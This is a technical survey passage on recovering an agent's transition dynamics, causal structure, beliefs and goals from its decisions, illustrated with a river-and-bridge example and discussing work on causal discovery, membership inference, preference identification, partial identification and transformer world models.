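To see how choices can reveal causes, suppose the river is high half the time. The bridge holds 50% of the time when the water is high and 90% when it is low, or 70% overall. High water may weaken the bridge, or a collapsed bridge may dam the river and raise the water. Observation alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both can produce exactly these frequencies.

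The investigator can open a sluice gate to force the water low or close it to force the water high. When the agent chooses, it knows what she has done but can't see the river. If high water weakens the bridge, an optimal agent behaves as follows.

| Water | Chance that the bridge holds | Alteration mixed in | Agent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.7 | Reinforce the bridge | $q = 0.633$ |
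| Forced low | 0.9 | Remove the bridge | $q = 0.900$ |
| Forced high | 0.5 | Reinforce the bridge | $q = 0.380$ |

If the collapsed bridge raises the water, the sluice gate has no effect on the bridge. The chance of holding is then 0.7 in all three rows, and the agent always switches at 0.633 when she offers to reinforce the bridge. So we can tell from the switching points which explanation is correct. If it is the first, we can also tell that the water is high half the time, since the overall chance of 0.7 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9.

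The general proof similarly fixes all the variables except one and finds the probabilities of the remaining one. If changing a single fixed variable changes these probabilities, that variable is a direct cause. With 10 yes-or-no variables, there are $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ such settings, each with its own switching point to find, so the full procedure quickly becomes impractical.

### How the error grows with regret

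An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the agent could switch anywhere between $q = 0.878$ and $q = 0.922$, and the investigator's estimate of $p$ would be between 0.878 and 0.923. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.04 roughly doubles the largest possible error, from 0.023 to 0.047. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows linearly when the regret is small.

The graph returned by Richens and Everitt's procedure may omit weak causes. Suppose high water lowers the bridge's chance of holding only from 0.71 to 0.69. An agent could ignore the water, always treat the chance as 0.70, and never lose more than 0.01. With $\rho = 0.02$, the investigator therefore can't tell whether the water affects the bridge.

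They also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies whose regret is proportionally small. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, they showed that their procedure could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions.

The restriction to decisions that don't influence the environment is a severe limitation here because it excludes Markov decision processes in general. Among the cases it excludes are the version of the river in which a failed crossing returns the agent to the fork, and the example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) of a self-driving car that changes the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction and apply their results to sequential decisions in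 partly hidden environments. Their algorithm queries an agent that acts optimally after each alteration, and it can use the investigator's existing causal knowledge.

### Why new environments require more than new goals

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment has to know the transition dynamics, as we saw with the bets on crossings. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. In their example, the state has two variables, $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ influences $Y$ within the same time step. The transition dynamics give the probability of each pair of next values. These probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but almost any such set of probabilities could also arise if $Y$ influenced $X$.

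At the river, the four probabilities are:

| | Bridge holds | Bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Water high | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Water low | 0.45 | 0.05 |

An agent that knows this table can work out its chances of achieving any goal, such as crossing while the water is high. It doesn't need to know whether the water affects the bridge or the bridge affects the water. Two agents that disagreed about this could make the same choice under every goal. But if someone forced the water low, one would take the bridge, expecting it to hold 90% of the time, and the other would take the detour.

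The transition dynamics contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. If the agent could open the sluice gate, the effect on the bridge would be part of $T$, and an investigator could learn it by varying the goals. She needs altered environments only for changes the agent can't make.

Altered environments also have a disadvantage, because an agent with a single goal reveals only what influences that goal. If the bridge affects the water but the agent's utility doesn't depend on the water, the theorem doesn't guarantee that she can recover anything about it.

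### Does a more general agent reveal more or less?

Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that generalise well may leak less about their training environments. The theorems seem to imply the opposite, since they show that more accurate models can be extracted from agents that handle more goals or more alterations.

The two claims are about different kinds of generalisation. We can compare three agents at the river, all trained when the bridge held 90% of the time. The second also trained on many other bridges.

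| Agent | Behaviour | What it reveals about the original bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all changes | Always takes the bridge | $p \geq 0.81$ |
| Reads the current value of $p$ from a sign | Takes the bridge if the sign shows more than 0.81 | Nothing |
| Learns only how someone has altered the original bridge | Switches when the bridge remains with probability 0.9 | $p = 0.9$ |

The second and third agents both adapt well. The second can rely on the sign alone, without remembering any particular bridge. The third has to combine the announced change with what it knows about the original bridge, so its choices reveal $p$ exactly.

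The second agent is like a robot that can plan a route through any building it sees. An attacker who watches the robot perform one task can't easily tell which building it trained in, which is the situation Pan and colleagues have in mind. The theorems instead concern what someone can extract with many queries from an agent that is competent in one particular environment, either under many goals or after many alterations to it. An investigator who showed the robot many invented floor plans could still learn some dynamics, such as that walls block movement, but not where the walls were in its training building.

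### What the experiments show so far

Pan and colleagues didn't test their suggestion. They trained each target policy in a single environment and didn't compare these policies with ones trained in many. The racing policy that did equally well on three of the five surfaces is weak evidence that some generalisation isn't enough to protect a policy. If policies trained on those three surfaces had been indistinguishable, a classifier's expected accuracy would have been at most 60%, but theirs reached 94.3%.

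The forgetting experiment by Ye and colleagues is weak evidence for the opposite, since the map search did poorly on an agent trained in several environments. But the experiment included no comparison agent trained in a single environment, so it is hard to say whether the variety of environments caused the poor result.

Recent privacy research often concerns *membership inference*, which means determining whether particular data was used in training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies this for models trained with rewards that a program can check. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, study robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. They fine-tuned each policy on half of a set of demonstrations and kept the other half for comparison. One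 attack needs only the policy's actions, and classifies a demonstration as training data if those actions closely match the demonstrated ones.

The table shows how well this attack worked on one policy during fine-tuning, measured as the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Fine-tuning steps | Attack score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
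| 3,000 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 and later | 0.92–0.93 |

Task success rose from 60% at 1,000 steps to around 70% at later checkpoints, so a policy can get better at its task while becoming easier to link to its training data. But the policy saw the same 216 demonstrations repeatedly, and Peng and colleagues didn't vary how diverse the training environments were, so this result doesn't refute Pan and colleagues' suggestion. In addition, the attack identifies recordings rather than transition dynamics.

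Researchers could test this directly by training policies on 1, 10 and 100 floor plans and running the same map search on each policy. With several training maps, they would have to check whether the recovered map matched any of them, and how often it would match one by chance. They would also need to compare policies with similar success rates and similar numbers of passes over each map. Otherwise, they might attribute a reduction in leakage to the variety of maps when it came from training less on each one.

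## When the agent's goals or beliefs are also unknown

The methods so far take the agent's reward or goal as given. When it is unknown, many combinations of goal and dynamics explain the same choice.

Suppose a failed crossing of the river returns the agent to the fork, and the detour takes four steps. If arriving by either route gives a reward of 1, an agent that takes the detour shows that $p$ is at most 0.212. But the detour might pass something the agent likes, so that arriving that way gives a reward of $x$ instead. The detour is then worth $0.656x$, and the upper limit on $p$ depends on $x$.

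| Payoff of the detour ($x$) | What taking the detour implies |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $p \leq 0.094$ |
| 1 | $p \leq 0.212$ |
| 1.2 | $p \leq 0.411$ |
| 1.3 | $p \leq 0.644$ |
| 1.4 | Nothing |

If $x$ is above 1.37, the agent would avoid even a perfect bridge, so an investigator who knows nothing about $x$ can't exclude any value of $p$. She learns only which pairs of $x$ and $p$ are possible. For example, $p = 0.5$ requires $x$ to be at least 1.25, and $p = 0.9$ requires $x$ to be at least 1.36.

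Trying other detours doesn't help if they all give the same unknown reward $x$. The bridge and every detour are worth 1.3 times as much to an agent with $p = 0.644$ and $x = 1.3$ as to one with $p = 0.212$ and $x = 1$, so both agents rank the routes identically at every length. Noise in their choices doesn't distinguish them either if the investigator must also estimate the inverse temperature $\beta$. If each agent commits to one route per trip, the first with $\beta = 10$ and the second with $\beta = 13$ take the bridge equally often, whatever the length of the detour.

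A toll of known size does separate the two agents. Suppose the investigator charges a toll at the end of a two-step detour. The first agent switches to the bridge when the toll reaches 0.19, and the second when it reaches 0.247. This works only if she knows how the agent values the toll compared with the reward of 1 for crossing the bridge.

### Belief and desire in decision theory

This ambiguity also arises in decision theory. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each state of the world. The probabilities are unique only under the convention that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state.

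Suppose we drop the convention, and the agent bets coins on whether the bridge will hold tomorrow. It is indifferent between receiving one coin if the bridge holds and four coins if it fails. Two explanations fit this indifference equally well.

| | Bridge holds | Bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins are always worth the same** | | |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of a coin | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
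| **Coins are worth more if the bridge holds** | | |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of a coin | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability × value | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent might value coins more when the bridge holds because it can then spend them at a market across the river. Its bets depend only on the products in the table, and these are the same in both explanations. In general, an agent that receives $x_s$ in state $s$ has expected utility

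$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right]$$

so we can replace its beliefs $P$ with any other probabilities $Q$, provided $Q$ is positive in every state, and rescale the utilities to compensate. No bet will reveal the difference.

Under Savage's convention, we choose the explanation in which coins have a constant value, but the choice of coins is arbitrary. Suppose coins do have a constant value, and a ferry ticket is worth one coin if the bridge holds and four if it fails. The agent is then indifferent between receiving a ticket if the bridge holds and receiving one if it fails. Someone who recorded only bets in tickets, and assumed that tickets have a constant value, would conclude that the bridge is as likely to fail as to hold. In *State-dependent utilities* (a 2016 reprint of a 1990 paper), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane trace a puzzle that Savage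 noticed to this kind of switch, in which two equivalent representations treat different things as constant.

One way to separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities is to ask how it would choose under probabilities set by the investigator. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive beliefs and utilities together by requiring that the agent's actual preferences be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical distribution over states. At the river, the investigator might ask how the agent would bet if the bridge held half the time. If it would then trade one coin paid when the bridge holds for one paid when it fails, coins are worth the same to it in both states, and its actual belief that the bridge holds is 0.8. If it would still ask for four coins paid when the bridge fails, coins are worth four times as much to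 it when the bridge holds, and its actual belief is 0.5.

Later researchers disagree about how much this achieves. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique belief, while a different system by Karni and Schmeidler does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses two sets of preferences, one over ordinary acts and one over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize, and requires them to agree within each state. Schervish and colleagues also introduce hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the state and the prize.

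All of these remedies require information beyond the agent's ordinary choices. If the policy responds to announced changes, an investigator could get this information by announcing, for instance, that a coin toss will decide whether the bridge holds. She would have to assume that the agent believes her and that the announcement doesn't change what it wants. If the policy ignores announcements, she can't use it to learn what the agent would do in the hypothetical case.

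### The same problem in economics

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. They estimate the transition probabilities from records of what happened, treat these estimates as people's beliefs, and attribute whatever remains unexplained in the choices to preferences.

Even then, the agent's choices don't determine a unique set of preferences. John Rust argued in 1994 that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward and discount factor explain the same choices. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that the discount factor, the distribution of unobserved influences, and the value of one reference option are among the things an analyst has to fix in advance. In the river example, she could use the bridge as the reference option and fix its payoff at 1 before estimating the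 detour's.

If an agent's beliefs are wrong and the analyst assumes they are correct, she will infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the bridge holds 90% of the time, but commuters believe it holds only 20% of the time and therefore take the four-step detour. An economist who assumes they know the correct figure concludes that arriving by the detour must be worth at least 1.36 to them. She also predicts that publishing the bridge's true record would change nothing, since she thinks everyone already knows it. In fact, if arriving by either route is worth 1, every commuter would switch to the bridge.

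Some researchers estimate beliefs instead, as in the study of tennis servers mentioned earlier. Charles Manski proposed in 2004 that economists ask people directly how likely they think events are, because the same choices can result from many combinations of preferences and expectations. The answers are useful only if they match the beliefs people act on.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

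Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't separate an agent's goals from its irrationality. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner can be perfect, biased or perverse. In their setting, the observer knows the environment's dynamics and the agent's complete policy, and wants to find the reward.

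Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs that policy. The table applies this idea to an agent that takes the four-step detour, this time with $p$ unknown.

| How the agent plans | What it receives | What the detour implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | 1 for arriving | $p \leq 0.212$ |
| Chooses the worst route | −1 for arriving | $p \leq 0.212$ |
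| Chooses the worst route | 1 for arriving | $p \geq 0.212$ |
| Always takes the detour | Anything | Nothing |
| Considers only the next reward | 1 for stepping onto the detour | Nothing |

The first two rows imply the same limit because reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out. This ambiguity doesn't matter to an investigator who wants only the dynamics. But the first and third rows share a reward and lead to opposite conclusions about $p$, so knowing the reward isn't enough unless she also knows that the agent is trying to obtain it.

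Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that explains a policy can be used to compute that policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A planner that always outputs the policy, combined with a reward of zero, takes only a few more lines than the policy, so this degenerate pair is among the simplest explanations. Another is a planner that considers only the next reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.

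They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. Their evidence includes the variation between cultures in how people judge rationality. Their argument about reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing a reasonable planner and its reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

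One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and point out that one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol. Their result covers only languages that have short expressions for operations such as reversing a reward. An investigator would need a reason to prefer a language without them, and that reason would already contain a judgement about which explanations are reasonable.

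A more promising objection is that the shortest program for a policy may contain a part that represents a goal and a part that plans. Someone who could inspect the program might recognise these parts, but an investigator with black-box access sees only the output, and rewriting the program with different labels doesn't change the output.

People can infer each other's goals, and they often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. They see promise in methods that start with a noisily rational planner and then adjust it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The behaviour models used earlier to infer dynamics are strong normative assumptions.

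### Estimating reward and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use trajectories that include next states to try to jointly estimate the reward $R$, the real dynamics $T$, and the dynamics $\hat T$ that the agent believes in. They maximise the likelihood given earlier, which includes the probabilities of both the agent's choices and the next states, except that the choices now depend on $R$ and $\hat T$ instead of $T$.

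The two scores share no unknowns. The recorded next states determine $T$, but $R$ and $\hat T$ appear only in the policy, where a change in one can offset a change in the other, as with $x$ and $p$ in the river example. Herman and colleagues therefore assume in their experiments that the expert knows the real dynamics, so $\hat T = T$. The next states then also constrain the estimate of the agent's beliefs, and the agent's choices give information about transitions that the records cover poorly.

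They tested this on a simulated navigation task based on a satellite image. The agent could move in four directions or stay in place. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent slipped to one side. In forest, a move succeeded only 30% of the time. The reward depended on reaching the goal and on image brightness, which favoured roads. The method had to estimate two reward weights and 45 dynamics parameters.

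The method recovered more accurate dynamics than counting transitions, and predicted the expert's behaviour better than two methods that didn't adjust the dynamics to the expert's choices. It also did better when Herman and colleagues transferred the estimates to a second satellite image. The advantage was greatest with few demonstrations, as expected, because with plenty of data the next states alone would be enough to estimate the dynamics.

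The problem was much easier than an unrestricted one. All forest cells shared the same dynamics, as did all open cells, so a few observed moves in one part of the forest gave information about the rest. The reward had only two unknown weights, and the simulated expert had correct beliefs and followed exactly the noisy model that the method assumed. Benac and colleagues likewise report that a version of Inverse Transition Learning that also estimates the reward performs about as well as one that receives the true reward. But their method, too, relies on recorded next states and on an expert who is close to optimal in the real environment.

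These results show that joint estimation can work when next states and strong structural rules are available. An investigator with only a policy has no next states. In the river example, she would again be unable to tell whether the policy reflects a poor bridge or an attractive detour.

### Recovering mistaken beliefs from known tasks

Reddy and colleagues allow the agent's beliefs about the dynamics to be wrong, but they need to know the rewards for several tasks. They watch a person perform those tasks and infer the dynamics the person seems to believe in. They can then use those beliefs to work out what the person wants in a new task. They assume the real dynamics are known or learned separately.

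The method fits a separate table or network of action values $Q_i$ for each task $i$, but only one set of believed dynamics $\hat T$ for all tasks. It minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a} e_i(s,a)^2$$

where $D_i$ contains the person's actions in task $i$, and $e_i(s,a)$ is the amount by which $Q_i$ violates the soft Bellman equation under $\hat T$. The first term rewards values that explain the actions. The second, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher sets, forces those values to follow from a single set of beliefs.

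With only one task, the method has a trivial solution in which the person believes every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using several tasks with different goals, since no action can lead straight to all of them. They also try restricting the believed next states to ones that are possible in the real environment, which assumes the person knows the available moves but confuses which button makes each one.

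In one test, simulated users navigated a $7 \times 7$ grid in which any cell could be the target. The users confused the four direction buttons, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid. Accuracy improved with more tasks, and confusion that was the same everywhere was much easier to recover. The restriction to possible next states helped with that kind of confusion but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

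A second simulated user had to steer an object that kept moving after each push, but behaved as if the object had no inertia. After 1,000 demonstrations in each of 49 tasks, the method correctly inferred that the user expected the buttons to control velocity instead of acceleration.

Reddy and colleagues also compared their method, which first learns the agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, with a variant of Herman and colleagues' joint method, which estimates the reward and the beliefs simultaneously. The variant did better than chance but much worse than their method. They add that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

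The study of Lunar Lander applied the method to 12 people. Each person gave five demonstrations at each of nine landing sites, which served as the tasks. Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, controlled the physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and represented a player's beliefs as a probability distribution over those combinations. Game speed mattered most, and the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

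To test the inferred beliefs, the researchers used them to assist the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system inferred where the player expected the lander to go and carried out the action that would actually bring it closest to that place. Players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

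This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics are useful, but weaker evidence that they match what the players believed. A player with slow reactions may know exactly how fast the lander falls and still press the keys too late, which would look like a belief in a slower game. None of the 100 candidates included a reaction delay, so the method could not represent this explanation. An earlier method for brain–machine interface users, which Reddy and colleagues describe as related work, does include a delay in sensory feedback.

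The effect of the assistance doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with slow reactions too. The method inferred the same dynamics from each participant's own play as from that of earlier participants, but this agreement doesn't settle the question either, because the players could have shared a misunderstanding of the physics or the limits of human reaction time. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

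### Bets judged by the agent's own model

As noted at the start, the procedure of Richens and colleagues returns an agent's subjective dynamics if we assume that it does nearly as well as possible according to its own model $M$:

$$P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_M(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

The questions, the calculations and the error bound stay the same.

Suppose the agent bets on the number of successful crossings in 100 attempts, and switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at $k = 32$. If it bets optimally, the switch is consistent with a success probability between 0.316 and 0.326 per crossing. Whether this is the bridge's actual success probability or only the agent's belief about it depends, as before, on where the investigator assumes the agent is competent.

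Richens and colleagues point out that recovering beliefs this way requires less than Savage's theorem does. The theorem needs a complete ranking of the available actions, while a policy reveals only the preferred one. It also requires strict rationality, which they say most current systems lack, whereas here the agent may be imperfectly consistent with its model. Savage has to infer the agent's utility as well, while here the investigator supplies the goal and assumes that the agent adopts it and is indifferent between the two ways of achieving it.

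That last assumption matters because an agent with unequal desires can bet as if it held a different belief. Suppose the agent believes that $p = 0.30$ but cares twice as much about winning with many crossings as about winning with few. It then bets on "more than $k$" until the alternative is at least twice as likely, and switches at 32 instead of 30. An agent that believes $p = 0.32$ and has no such preference would make the same bets.

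Longer bets reduce this error. The agent chooses the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other, so its failure rate according to its own model is at most 1/2. The theorem therefore still applies, and its error bound falls from 0.065 with 100 attempts to 0.0065 with 10,000. By contrast, in the single bet on whether the bridge will hold, a factor of two in the value of a coin could make a belief of 0.5 look like 0.67.

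They don't completely remove the ambiguity. If the agent's desire to win grew by about 10% with every successful crossing, its bets would match a belief of 0.32 at every length. It would then care more than 11,000 times as much about a win with 100 successful crossings as about a win with none. An investigator can reasonably dismiss this possibility in most cases, but she has to rely on an assumption about the agent's desires rather than on its bets.

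Assuming that the agent is near-optimal by its own model also means assuming that it has a model and plans well with it. If it miscalculates its chances, the recovered probability may match neither the bridge's true reliability nor the agent's belief about it.

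## Checking an inferred environment and reporting what remains uncertain

Earlier, an agent at the river chose the bridge over a three-step detour but not over a two-step one, which implies that $p$ is between 0.299 and 0.474 if a failed crossing returns the agent to the fork. The investigator derived this range from those two choices, so it necessarily fits them. Before relying on it, she needs to run tests that it could fail.

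### Five checks

She should first work out how well she could do without the policy. If she considered every value of $p$ equally likely, her best guess would be 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. The middle of her range is off by at most 0.088, so she has learned something from the choices if her assumptions hold. She can use this comparison to detect accuracy that comes from her assumptions or from an easy test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of an easy test. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

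Next, she should run her method on simulated agents from environments she knows, including some agents that break her assumptions. This detects programming mistakes and shows whether a false assumption would produce a warning. Suppose she simulates a noisy agent with $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$ that commits to one route per trip. She queries each of the two detours once and treats the answers as optimal. Her range contains the true value in only 37% of runs. In 15%, the two choices contradict each other, so she knows something is wrong. In the remaining 48%, she gets a range that excludes the true value and no warning. Repeating each query would reveal the noise.

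If the method involves a search, she should start it from several random points and compare the results. If the solutions differ but fit equally well, the evidence isn't enough to choose between them. If some fit much worse than others, the search is getting stuck, which is how Benac and colleagues explain the poor worst-case results of the maximum-causal-entropy method. She should also keep every solution that fits nearly as well as the best one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes estimators of this kind and warns that the single best-fitting value may move between parts of the identified set without covering all of it.

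Agreement between restarts can be misleading. A method that breaks ties in favour of the most reliable bridge returns $p = 1$ from every starting point for any agent that crosses, even though lower values may fit equally well. Searching for the lowest and highest values of $p$ that fit avoids this problem.

The fourth check is to predict the agent's behaviour under goals that she didn't use for fitting. For every value in her range, the agent should take the bridge when the alternative is a five-step detour, where the threshold is 0.160. If it takes the detour, at least one of her assumptions is wrong. She learns little if it takes the bridge, because an agent that crosses every bridge unless the detour is very short would do the same.

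A better test is to predict a change in behaviour. If the five-step detour gives a reward of $x$ instead of 1, it is worth $0.590x$. For every value in her range, the predicted choice is then the bridge at $x = 1.2$ and the detour at $x = 1.4$. Benac and colleagues likewise chose a reward for their new-reward test whose best actions differed from those the expert had demonstrated.

Finally, she should vary the behaviour model to find out which conclusions depend on it. The table shows what the two original choices imply under different assumptions. The discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

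| Assumption about the agent | Range of $p$ | Must it take the bridge against a five-step detour? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.299–0.474 | Yes |
| Optimal, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 0.330–0.497 | Yes |
| Always within 0.01 of the best value | 0.258–0.506 | Yes |
| Always within 0.05 of the best value | 0.094–0.683 | No |

The prediction about the five-step detour still holds if the discount factor is wrong or the agent makes small mistakes, but not if the agent makes larger ones. The limits of the range change in every row, so she shouldn't report them to three decimal places without naming the behaviour model.

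### Reporting the whole set

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if its identified set is smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows.

His basic example is missing data, which we can adapt to the river. Suppose a camera films 100 crossings, of which 60 succeed and 20 fail, and the other 20 recordings are lost. The share of successful crossings is then between 0.60 and 0.80. The losses may be related to the outcomes, since a flood that breaks the bridge might also break the camera. Many researchers would assume they are unrelated and report 0.75. If the camera kept losing a fifth of the recordings, the range would stay 0.20 wide however many crossings it filmed.

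Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. He recommends starting with weak assumptions and showing what each stronger one adds, as in the table of behaviour models. He criticises the common practice of making exact predictions from unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". He also objects to choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, because he knows of no serious foundation for believing simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

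The investigator should therefore report the range from 0.299 to 0.474, the assumptions behind it, and any conclusions that hold throughout it. One such conclusion, which someone else can test, is that the agent will choose the bridge over a five-step detour. The range does not determine whether $p$ exceeds 0.4. Its midpoint, 0.387, is no evidence that $p$ is below 0.4, since both choices fit 0.45 just as well as 0.35. To settle the question, she can propose a test with a reward of 1.325 for the five-step detour, where an optimal agent takes the bridge only if $p$ is above about 0.4.

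*Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of a method for estimating causal effects, raises the concern that researchers who report only bounds can miss relevant information. Two datasets may give the same bounds on an average effect when only one shows an effect in some part of the population. Bounds on the dynamics can also hide information. In the example of the agent that took a ten-step detour to avoid a two-span bridge, either span could have any reliability from 0 to 1, so separate ranges for the spans would be uninformative. But the chance that both hold can't exceed 0.43, and the researcher should report that limit.

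A range for $p$ can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose someone with the agent's goal and discount factor has to choose between the bridge and a sure alternative worth 0.75. For $p$ between 0.299 and 0.474, the bridge is worth between 0.729 and 0.810. Choosing the bridge therefore loses at most 0.021 compared with the better option, while choosing the alternative could lose as much as 0.060. Under *minimax regret*, a rule that Manski considers reasonable, the person chooses the option with the smaller worst-case loss, which is the bridge.

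### When no environment fits

Sometimes the identified set is empty, as for the agent that took the bridge when the detour was two steps but avoided it when the detour was five. In such cases, *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) relaxes an assumption just to the point where a solution first exists, called the *falsification point*. If we let the agent fall short of the best value by up to $\varepsilon$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that gives a nonempty set is about 0.048, and at that value only values of $p$ near 0.196 remain.

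The range is narrow because the relaxed assumption only just allows a solution, not because the estimate is precise. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.06 widens the range to between 0.123 and 0.207.

This repair also assumes that a single environment explains all the agent's choices. If the agent instead follows unrelated habits in different situations, or acts as if the bridge were reliable under one goal and weak under another, a method designed to return an environment will usually still return one.

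### Valid directions from an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues studied this possibility by training transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, corresponds to the transition dynamics, and the trained network corresponds to the policy.

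The networks did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all their proposed turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were as short as possible. Vafa and colleagues added two tests that use longer sequences of turns. The *compression* test takes two partial routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes partial routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the accepted continuations differ where the real map requires it.

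They also tested detours by giving each proposed turn a set probability of being replaced with a random legal one. The last three columns show the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
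| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The test of legal turns doesn't distinguish the three networks, but the other tests do. The networks trained on shortest paths had few examples of a taxi leaving the best route, and they almost always failed when one turn in ten was a detour.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network, using real streets wherever possible and adding others only when needed to explain the routes. The result included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly relabelled turns in valid routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent and that occasional errors alone did not explain its flaws.

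Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. From its internal activity, they could identify the current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. Simple probes of that activity also predicted the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new position, so it was using the encoded position.

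According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occur because the network loses track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping ways and can confuse them on unfamiliar journeys. The start and destination were typically 32 moves apart in the map-drawing test, but only 9 in training. The control's random relabelling doesn't imitate this kind of mistake. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with frequent adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support their explanation, but the scores are still well short of perfect.

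Their explanation doesn't account for the failures of the networks trained on shortest paths. In the smaller one, probes identified the position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections and found the correct next intersection for 24% of moves.

Someone with black-box access can't make these measurements. If the map she reconstructs is incoherent, the policy may contain no coherent map, or it may contain one but lose track of its position, so she should report only that the behaviour fits no single map. She could look for signs of the second explanation by testing shorter, more familiar journeys. Beckmann and colleagues found that moving the destination farther away, with the initial routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. If errors become rare on short journeys, she may be able to recover the map from those.

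She can also adapt the compression test to other policies by bringing the agent to the same state along different paths. At the river, she might compare the agent's choice when it first reaches the fork with its choice there after three failed crossings. If the choices differ, the agent may be confused, or it may have learned from the failures that the bridge is weak. In either case, she shouldn't fit one fixed $p$ to both choices.

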